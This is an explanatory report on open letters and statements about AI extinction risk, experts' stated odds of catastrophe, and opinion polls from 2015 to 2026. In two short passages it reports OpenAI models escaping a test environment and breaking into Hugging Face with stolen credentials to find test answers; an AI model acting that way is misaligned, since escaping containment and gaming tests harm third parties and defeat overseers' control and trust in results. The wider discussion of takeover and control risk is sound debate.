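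The institute replied that the two kinds of concern are not mutually exclusive, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Hendrycks likewise said that the world needed to deal with immediate risks such as misinformation as well as the risk of extinction. McKibben, who has worked on climate change for decades, had more reason than most to fear that AI would compete with it for public attention. When Meyer asked about this, McKibben answered that after watching the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, he was always hopeful that it might address one such challenge in time.

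Gebru and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. Its signatories mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and recommended watermarks for synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues had also proposed. But the signatories wrote nothing about exploited workers or stolen data. The evidence among researchers points against the objection that warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns. Most of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed cared mainly about present or near-term harms, and most researchers in AI Impacts' survey that autumn were seriously concerned about deepfakes. But the objection was largely about politicians and journalists, who may behave differently.

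A second complaint was that the signers had something to gain. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and Musk had co-founded OpenAI before leaving on poor terms. A pause at GPT-4's level would have held back OpenAI while companies with weaker models could have kept training. The institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, accused the people who wrote the letter of "virtue signaling" and thought they had lost credibility with AI developers. That did not turn every developer against such warnings, since Hoffman's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed the statement in May.

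The May statement raised the opposite suspicion, that it would require nothing of the companies. Meyer argued that its vagueness suited people like Altman because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. Altman also supported government licences for companies that make the largest models. Large companies can more easily afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, so a rule introduced for safety could protect established firms from smaller competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

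This is a good reason to discount the executives' signatures as evidence of danger, although a self-interested warning can still be correct. The reason is much weaker for Hinton, who had given up a job at Google, or for professors such as Bengio and Russell. Gebru and colleagues had already argued that academics in AI are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That is true of many, but those academics could have pleased their funders more easily by saying nothing.

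Other critics found the danger implausible, and some told journalists that the technology was too immature to threaten anyone's existence. Roose observed that researchers who predicted great disruption sometimes did not explain how it would happen. The institute conceded that it might be wrong about how soon machines would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. The May statement was more open to this objection than the letter because it was a single sentence, with no room for an argument. Its signers asked readers to trust their judgment. That is reasonable for someone with no time to study the subject, but it was unlikely to persuade colleagues who had studied it and disagreed.

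The part of the objection that calls AI systems too primitive to worry about no longer holds, given what they can now do. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's systems, looking for the answers to a test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own, and the incident was far less serious than extinction.

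### What governments did afterwards

Officials cited both texts. The institute reported within days that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, was using the pause letter to urge member states to adopt ethical rules for AI faster. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence in her State of the Union address in September 2023.

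The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists other events that followed the letter. The European Union strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress held hearings on large-scale risks, and the White House called emergency meetings. Technology companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Britain organized its summit for November.

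The order of events doesn't establish that the two statements caused the official activity that followed. The European Union already had a draft law to strengthen. The White House was paying attention before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also impressed politicians directly, and probably prompted both the statements and much of the official activity. A politician who quoted a warning in a speech found it useful, but may have wanted the same policy anyway.

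Axios made the more modest and more believable claim that the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had backed the letter, said its purpose was to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. It did well by that standard, but it had achieved little toward binding rules by September 2023, when another signer, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that no new laws had passed.

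### Later statements

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They listed human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but their demands were about employees' freedom to raise concerns. They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and not to retaliate against people who go public when those channels fail.

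In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement with a much stronger demand than its 2023 pause letter. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people from far outside technology, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The institute now counts 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as for the pause letter.

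On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that automating AI research could push capabilities "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research. The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), 1,171 about a day later, and 1,324 by 2 August.

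| Statement | Signatures | Typical signers | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | Academics, technologists and members of the public | Stop training systems beyond GPT-4 for six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Over 350 at release | AI professors and heads of AI companies | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 | Current and former AI company employees | Let employees speak about risks |
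| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 134,015 | Scientists, celebrities and members of the public | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | 1,171, later 1,324 | AI company employees | Develop the tools to slow AI research if necessary |

Outsiders asked for a pause and then for a ban, while people inside the companies endorsed making extinction risk from AI a priority and then asked for the means to slow down later. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but the signers of the employees' statement asked only for the ability to do so. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause. Some signers did, however. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote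 in a personal comment on the statement: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. The 2026 signers, who were the laboratories' own staff, gave much the same reason for needing outside help, writing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Meta was conspicuously absent from the extinction statement of May 2023, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in 2026. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as professors at Berkeley and the 2026 statement as vice presidents of Google and Meta.

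The risk of signing also varied by company. An unofficial copy of the first day's list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Their employees were therefore publicly agreeing with their employers, which takes less courage than disagreeing. Meta declined to comment, so its 62 signers probably took a greater risk. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

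OpenAI's support also committed it to little. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a rival letter, organized by Microsoft, against restrictions on models that anyone may download and run. OpenAI joined 235 signatories of that letter in the same few weeks. Nvidia and Amazon also signed it, but Anthropic did not. A company can support both letters without contradiction, and neither required OpenAI to choose between pacing AI development and keeping powerful models freely available, although governments would find the first much harder once the second had happened.

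## How leading researchers and executives changed their stated odds

Signing the 2023 statements did not involve giving a probability, but several signatories have given one elsewhere, usually because an interviewer asked. The table covers seven people. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis run AI companies. All but Musk and LeCun signed the extinction statement. An empty cell means the person gave no figure or no time period.

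| Person | Date | Outcome in question | Period | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | November 2015 | Machines surpass people and escape their control | Not before 2070 | |
| Hinton | December 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10 years | About 10% |
| Bengio | January 2016 | Dangerously intelligent machines | | |
| Bengio | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | | About 20% |
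| Bengio | July 2024 | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse | | |
| LeCun | September 2019 | Machines seek to dominate people | | |
| LeCun | October 2024 | AI threatens humanity's existence | | |
| LeCun | 2026 | "Doom" | | |
| Musk | August 2014 | AI proves more dangerous than nuclear weapons | | |
| Musk | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | | 10–20% |
| Musk | October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | | 10–20% |
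| Altman | February 2015 | Superhuman machines end humanity | | |
| Altman | December 2024 | Harm from superintelligence | | |
| Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | | 10–25% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | | 25% |
| Hassabis | October 2023 | Bioweapons, or a threat from superintelligence | | |
| Hassabis | July 2025 | AI catastrophe | | |

Most of the cells for a stated chance are empty, and the figures that exist are for at least five different outcomes.

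### Hinton

Long before he left Google, Hinton doubted that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. In a November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, he said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He also expected governments to use AI to terrorize people. But he thought human-level machines would come no sooner than 2070, and he admitted he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

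Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind mostly about when machines would become smarter than people. In May 2023 he told *The New York Times* that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Days later he predicted it would take 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

One reason Hinton changed his mind was the speed of progress. TechSpot quotes his advice to compare AI with what it was five years earlier: "Take the difference and propagate it forwards. That's scary." Another reason came from comparing chatbots with brains. He was still making this comparison in October 2023, when *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reported on his warnings. The largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots stored far more facts. Hinton had assumed for decades that networks would improve as they became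 more like brains, but he now suspected that their way of learning was already better. He was also struck by how easily digital systems share knowledge. A thousand copies of one model can each train on different data and then pool the changes to their connections, while people have to explain things to one another in sentences.

The comparison with brains is the weakest of these reasons. A chatbot learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more facts only because it has seen more of them. The point about copying is much stronger because it is true of any digital system.

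To explain why a smarter machine would harm people, Hinton relies on a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal people give them, and "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". In his first interviews after leaving Google, he had talked at least as much about misuse. Fortune (2023) reported his fear that Vladimir Putin would build killer robots, and his suggestion of a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

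Aaron Brindle, who had long handled Hinton's press at Google, warned him that publicly joining those who predict an AI catastrophe might overshadow everything else he had done. "I don't really care about my legacy," Hinton said in Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years was 10 to 20%. He had previously been quoted as saying 10%, and the presenter remarked that he was going up. He had also said that year that he personally put the existential risk above 50%, but gave 10 to 20% out of respect for colleagues who saw less danger. The lower range is his estimate after taking their views into account.

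In 2025 he gave the same range, 10 to 20%, for a different event, the chance that "these things will take over", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He added that experts could agree only that the chance was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%. dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that in July of that year he put the chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years at 20% and called such numbers gut feelings. In August 2026 he again gave 10 to 20%, and said that anyone who offers such a figure is making "a wild guess".

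Hinton's estimate has hardly changed, but the period it covers has shrunk from thirty years to ten. In September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a fair estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, though nobody really knew how to make one, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, while over ten years it is about 1.05% a year, a threefold increase that the headline figure doesn't show.

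He said something similar in that interview. According to 凤凰网, he had once thought in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or fewer. In 2023 he had given the first range for the arrival of machines smarter than people, so he may have been estimating when they would arrive, not when the disaster would happen.

### Bengio

Bengio was more dismissive than Hinton at first. In January 2016 he told *MIT Technology Review* that people who feared superintelligent machines were greatly overestimating the field's progress. He changed his mind over the winter of 2022 to 2023 because of ChatGPT. In July 2023 he told the US Senate that he had previously expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could come within two decades and possibly within a few years.

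He set out his reasoning in an essay that May, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. Brains are biological machines, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon do better, because it has more memory and can exchange information much faster. It could do harm without a body by hacking computers and paying or manipulating people. It might get a dangerous goal from a badly specified instruction, or from a person who wanted to cause destruction. The last possibility is important to his argument because even a perfect method of making AI obedient would not stop someone from ordering it to kill.

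Bengio also tried to explain why he had taken so long. In August 2023 he wrote that researchers like to feel good about their work, which makes it hard to accept that it might be dangerous. His explanation is plausible, and it counts against the common suspicion that researchers exaggerate the risk to seem important. But it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, since a researcher could overcome this bias and still be wrong about the risk.

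His best-known figure, about 20%, comes from a July 2023 interview with the Australian broadcaster ABC. Unusually, he explained how he reached it. He saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, a better than even chance that AI or people using it would then turn against humanity on a large scale, and perhaps a 50% chance of holding off the attack. These estimates give 20% if the second is 80%, but only 12.5% if it is 50%. The calculation is rough, but it lets readers see which part they disagree with.

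Yoshua Bengio has since mostly argued that the exact number is unimportant. In a July 2024 essay, he addressed objections to taking AI safety seriously and recommended caution because experts disagree and nobody knows how to make a superhuman system reliably safe. In 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

### LeCun's case against

LeCun saw the same chatbots and did not change his mind. In June 2023 he told reporters that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2024 he still dismissed talk of an existential threat and said AI had yet to match a house cat. He has three main arguments, which can be judged separately.

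The first argument, which LeCun made in early 2024, is that text provides little knowledge of the world. A large model is trained on about 10^13 word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. LeCun estimated that the eyes send the brain 20 million bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and so has taken in over 10^15 bytes by sight, about fifty times as much as the model. He concluded that systems trained mainly on text would never understand the physical world, plan well or reason reliably, and that human-level AI would need a different design.

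LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish his conclusion on its own, because most visual input is repetitive and people born blind grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. His prediction about reasoning has also held up poorly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, describes current models as superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert still finds them badly limited in intuition and creativity, so LeCun may still be partly right.

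Yann LeCun's argument about motives doesn't depend on the limits of language models. He had long held that machines would lack the drives that evolution gave animals, and in a 2019 essay he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the wish to dominate is one of those drives. He often cites orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary and have no interest in dominating others. The argument doesn't address Bostrom's worry, which requires no such wish. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and nobody has suggested that a wish to dominate was the reason.

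In reply to this kind of worry, LeCun proposes machines that predict the results of their actions and choose the actions that best meet an objective, subject to built-in guardrails. A household robot might have a fixed rule against swinging a knife when people are nearby. Such a machine could not violate its guardrails, because it would only choose actions that satisfy them. He accepts that choosing the guardrails will be difficult, but expects engineers to improve them gradually, as they did with jet engines, which nobody proved safe before building one.

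The main disagreement between LeCun and Hinton is whether AI can become safe the way jet engines did, through early failures that killed a limited number of people and taught engineers what to fix. LeCun expects capabilities to grow slowly enough for failures to be small and instructive. Hinton counters, in an interview quoted in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance". If LeCun is right about the pace, much of the case for alarm no longer holds, even if his views about chatbots and orangutans are wrong.

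LeCun worked for Meta throughout this period, and critics could attribute his optimism to his employer. He has since left to found AMI Labs and still holds the same view. Scribner reports that in 2026 LeCun called any estimate of p(doom) a wild guess and said that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton agrees that any such estimate is a wild guess.

### The executives in 2023 and 2024

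Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he testified to the Senate in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the sentence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in reply. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". He also asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models.

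Amodei focused his July 2023 testimony on biological weapons, which he thought AI might put within reach of many more people in two or three years. Hassabis told *The Guardian* that October that the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

Amodei and Altman sounded more optimistic in 2024. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. Altman wrote about coming prosperity in September, and in December he said that artificial general intelligence would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He added that the safety concerns applied mostly to the longer period between artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

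The companies also had to respond to a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal and that the bill would slow innovation. Google and Meta also opposed it, and LeCun warned of apocalyptic consequences for the AI industry. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

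The executives gave too few probabilities to support the claim that they stopped believing in the danger once regulation became real. Altman and Hassabis gave no figure in 2023 or 2024. Amodei said 10 to 25% in an October 2023 podcast, offered no new figure in 2024, and said 25% in 2025. *Machines of Loving Grace* did not retract his earlier estimate, and in it he wrote that he focused on risks because they were what stood between people and a good future. OpenAI's position does seem inconsistent with Altman's request for a licensing agency, though someone can consistently want a federal regulator and dislike a state one.

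At a conference in March 2024, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20%, "or something like that". He was running his own AI company by then, and thought the likely benefits outweighed the risk.

By September 2026, Altman and Amodei sounded gloomy again. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Amodei's published odds had stayed within his 2023 range through both changes of tone, which suggests that an executive's tone is a poor guide to their beliefs.

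### Why lists of p(doom) mislead

Journalists and campaigners like to list such figures together. Scribner's list in September 2026 put the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Musk at around 20%, Amodei at 10 to 25%, and Hinton at 10 to 20%. Using the midpoint of each range, the average is 38%, or 17.5% without Yampolskiy. Both averages leave out LeCun, the only sceptic on the list, because he had given no number.

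The estimates on the list also cover different outcomes. Amodei's covers civilization-scale disasters, including those caused by people misusing AI, whether or not they lead to human extinction. Hinton has used the same range for extinction and for a takeover. On the day Scribner's list appeared, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave Amodei's estimate as 25%, so Axios published two different but accurate figures for him within hours.

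Most of these numbers began as spoken remarks, typically round figures given in interviews with caveats that are lost when the figures are put in a table. The entries are also not independent. Musk took his range of 10 to 20% from Hinton in 2024, and a year later Hinton said he was in "the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Listing both names beside that range makes it look as if they reached it separately.

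Selection is the largest source of distortion in lists of experts' stated odds. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, but one respondent in ten gave at least 25%. That is about 270 people, and a list drawn only from them could quote everyone accurately and still be far more alarming than the survey as a whole. People with moderate views rarely get asked, and some decline to answer. Hassabis said in 2025 that a number would imply a precision that nobody has, though he thought the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. A list of percentages leaves out his answer, even though it is more informative than many of the numbers.

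### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He said executives softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post passed 150 million views.

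Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. His estimate is far higher than the 5% median among researchers surveyed in 2023, even though their estimates covered a whole century and an outcome that included disempowerment. GDN Online noted that Hubinger called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how a future system would kill everyone.

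Other insiders agreed. Samuel Marks, also of Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The most experienced respondents to AI Impacts' survey were slightly *less* worried than the rest, so if Marks is right, senior people at frontier companies hold different opinions from senior people in the field. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He gave no percentage in that warning. Later in the month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

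Many people suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon well, since he told Axios that he had left two months before his shares would have vested. Hubinger still had a stake in the company, but telling investors that his employer had no plan for controlling its main product would be an unlikely way to raise the share price.

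Lambert accepted that Coxon was sincere and that many employees shared his views, but thought that people in the leading laboratories work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also doubted their main premise, that AI which improves AI will soon run out of control, because he expected human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow the process. Lambert conceded that many of these insiders had repeatedly been right about AI's progress when he had not. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, gives a counterexample, a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

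Security specialists were calmer for another reason. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction*, that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice was an achievable first step. He declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

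Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, sharply criticized Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%, saying that it was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) adds that Huang called such forecasts hurtful. Huang sells the chips that the laboratories use, but his criticism had some merit. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still employ many radiologists.

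Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He calls the 10% a guess, so the comparison shouldn't be read as a precise calculation. But the argument is nearly as strong at 2%, and Huang would need his own evidence to show that the chance is too small to matter.

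## Opinion polls of the public

Many Americans worried that AI might threaten humanity well before Hinton or Bengio estimated the probability. The best evidence comes from Monmouth University (2023), which telephoned a national sample in January 2023 and asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Monmouth had first asked this question in 2015.

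| Answer | March–April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Adults polled | 1,005 | 805 |
| Published margin of error | ±3.1 points | ±5.7 points |

The share who were at least somewhat worried rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. The two polls' margins of error are not comparable, because Monmouth University adjusted only the 2023 margin for the way it drew and weighted its sample. That adjustment brought the 2023 margin to 5.7 points, about 1.65 times what it would be for a simple random sample of 805 people. If the same factor applies to 2015, that year's margin becomes about 5.1 points, and the margin for the difference between the two polls is √(5.7² + 5.1²), or about 7.7 points. The 11-point rise exceeds that margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

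The order of the questions might account for some of the rise. In 2023, but not in 2015, the interviewers had just asked about ChatGPT, students who cheat with it, and whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way one regulates drugs. People were no more pessimistic about AI overall in 2023 than in 2015. The share expecting it to do more harm than good went from 42% to 41%, and the share expecting it to hurt jobs went from 72% to 73%. The rise also has no simple link with the news. More people had heard "a lot" about AI in 2023 (35%, up from 12%), but in both years they were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

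Monmouth finished its second poll before the release of GPT-4 and the two public statements of 2023, so those can't have caused the increase. Two polls eight years apart don't show when the increase happened, but a British series gives a better idea. YouGov (2023) regularly asks Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were picked by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, when AI was the only cause chosen more often than in the previous round. In Britain, at least, most of the increase came within about fifteen months.

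Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed Americans in 2018, between Monmouth's two polls. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 12% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", and another 21% expected it to be bad on balance. These figures are lower than Monmouth's mainly because people can worry about an outcome without expecting it.

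Zhang and Dafoe also had each respondent rate five of fifteen global risks, such as cyberattacks and extreme weather. Respondents rated harm from AI within ten years among the least likely and least damaging. This ranking is more useful than the probabilities behind it, which implied that about eight of the fifteen disasters would strike within ten years, each seriously affecting at least a tenth of the world's people. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that respondents had gravitated to the middle option on the scale, labeled 40–60%.

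### After the spring of 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that the preceding question had mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov responded with a second poll a few days later. It put the question about pausing AI research after the one about extinction, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which one in ten did. The share who were concerned was again 46%. This suggests that the earlier result did not depend on the alarming introduction, although YouGov made several changes at once and some could have canceled others out.

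YouGov has since repeated the question several times. The December 2024 result below comes from a summary by MarketingProfs, a marketing website.

| Date | Adults | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 46% | YouGov |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 43% | YouGov |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 15% | 39% | YouGov |
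| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 43% | YouGov |

Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after the spring of 2023, and in June 2025 it was still slightly below its April 2023 level. The smaller polls have margins of error of about four points, so most of the changes from one poll to the next could be due to chance, but the overall fall is too large to be. The increase from 37% to 43% in 2025 only just exceeds the margin of error for a difference between two such polls, which is about 5.7 points.

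Gallup's polls with Bentley University show a similar dip on a more general question. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The Pew Research Center's figures are steadier. In August 2023, Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities*, also from Pew, reports 50% for 2025, up from 37% in 2021. None of the three series rises steadily from 2023. Perhaps the warnings of that spring frightened people, who then heard less about the subject or started using chatbots and found them harmless, but the pollsters didn't ask people why they had changed their minds.

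### How the wording decides the answer

Poll results in 2023 depended on the question. Three-quarters of Americans said they saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence, but hardly any ranked it first among such threats.

| What pollsters asked Americans in 2023 | Month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI someday threaten the existence of the human race? | August | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
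| Could AI threaten civilization? | May | 61% |
| Are you worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race's existence? | January | 55% |
| Will AI threaten humanity, or help it? | May | 54% "threaten" |
| Are you concerned that AI will end the human race? | April | 46% |
| Is extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years? | April | 22% |
| Is it at least moderately likely within 10 years? | April | 9% |
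| Which of these is the likeliest cause of human extinction? | April | 4% chose AI |

The August result is from a YouGov poll of registered voters, reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023). The May results are from Reuters/Ipsos, reported in Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023), and from Quinnipiac University, reported in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. The last three results are from a poll of 2,444 adults by the research organization Rethink Priorities, reported in Elsey and Moss's *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023). Elsey and Moss designed the poll partly to check YouGov's and Monmouth's findings.

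These answers hardly conflict. Someone might put the chance that AI ends humanity in the next fifty years at 5% and the chance that nuclear war does so at 10%. She would agree that AI could someday be a threat, and might well say that she is concerned. But she probably wouldn't call extinction from AI moderately likely, and she would choose nuclear war as the most likely cause, as 42% of respondents did. Nearly everyone who doesn't find the idea absurd will agree that AI "could" end humanity when the question sets no deadline, but a question that allows only one answer leaves out everyone who ranks AI second.

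Elsey and Moss also objected to the word "concerned", which respondents might take to mean how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. They therefore asked separately how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, and 72% worried only a little or not at all. They suspected that Monmouth's description of AI as computers that can "think for themselves" brought hostile machines to mind. That might help explain why 48% of their own respondents expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9% of Monmouth's. The answer options also differed, however, so the description may explain little of this gap.

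Naming a danger can make people more concerned. In its second April poll, YouGov asked about the end of the human race from any cause before naming specific ones, and 43% were concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. AI researchers similarly gave extinction through loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI in general.

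Wording sometimes has little effect on poll results. YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause in AI development: one with no arguments, one that cited technology leaders' fears, and one that also cited critics. Support for a pause was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively, though with only about 330 people per version, the test could have missed a modest effect. The version that cited only the leaders' fears had drawn 69% support a few days earlier, so the poll's timing or the surrounding questions apparently mattered more than the arguments. Elsey and Moss found 51% support with a more neutral text.

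### Who names AI without a prompt

In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It gave them no list of threats, to avoid suggesting AI to people who may never have considered it. Climate change was the most common answer (58%), followed by nuclear and similar weapons (42%), pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25%). Only 9% named AI, about the same share as named natural disasters.

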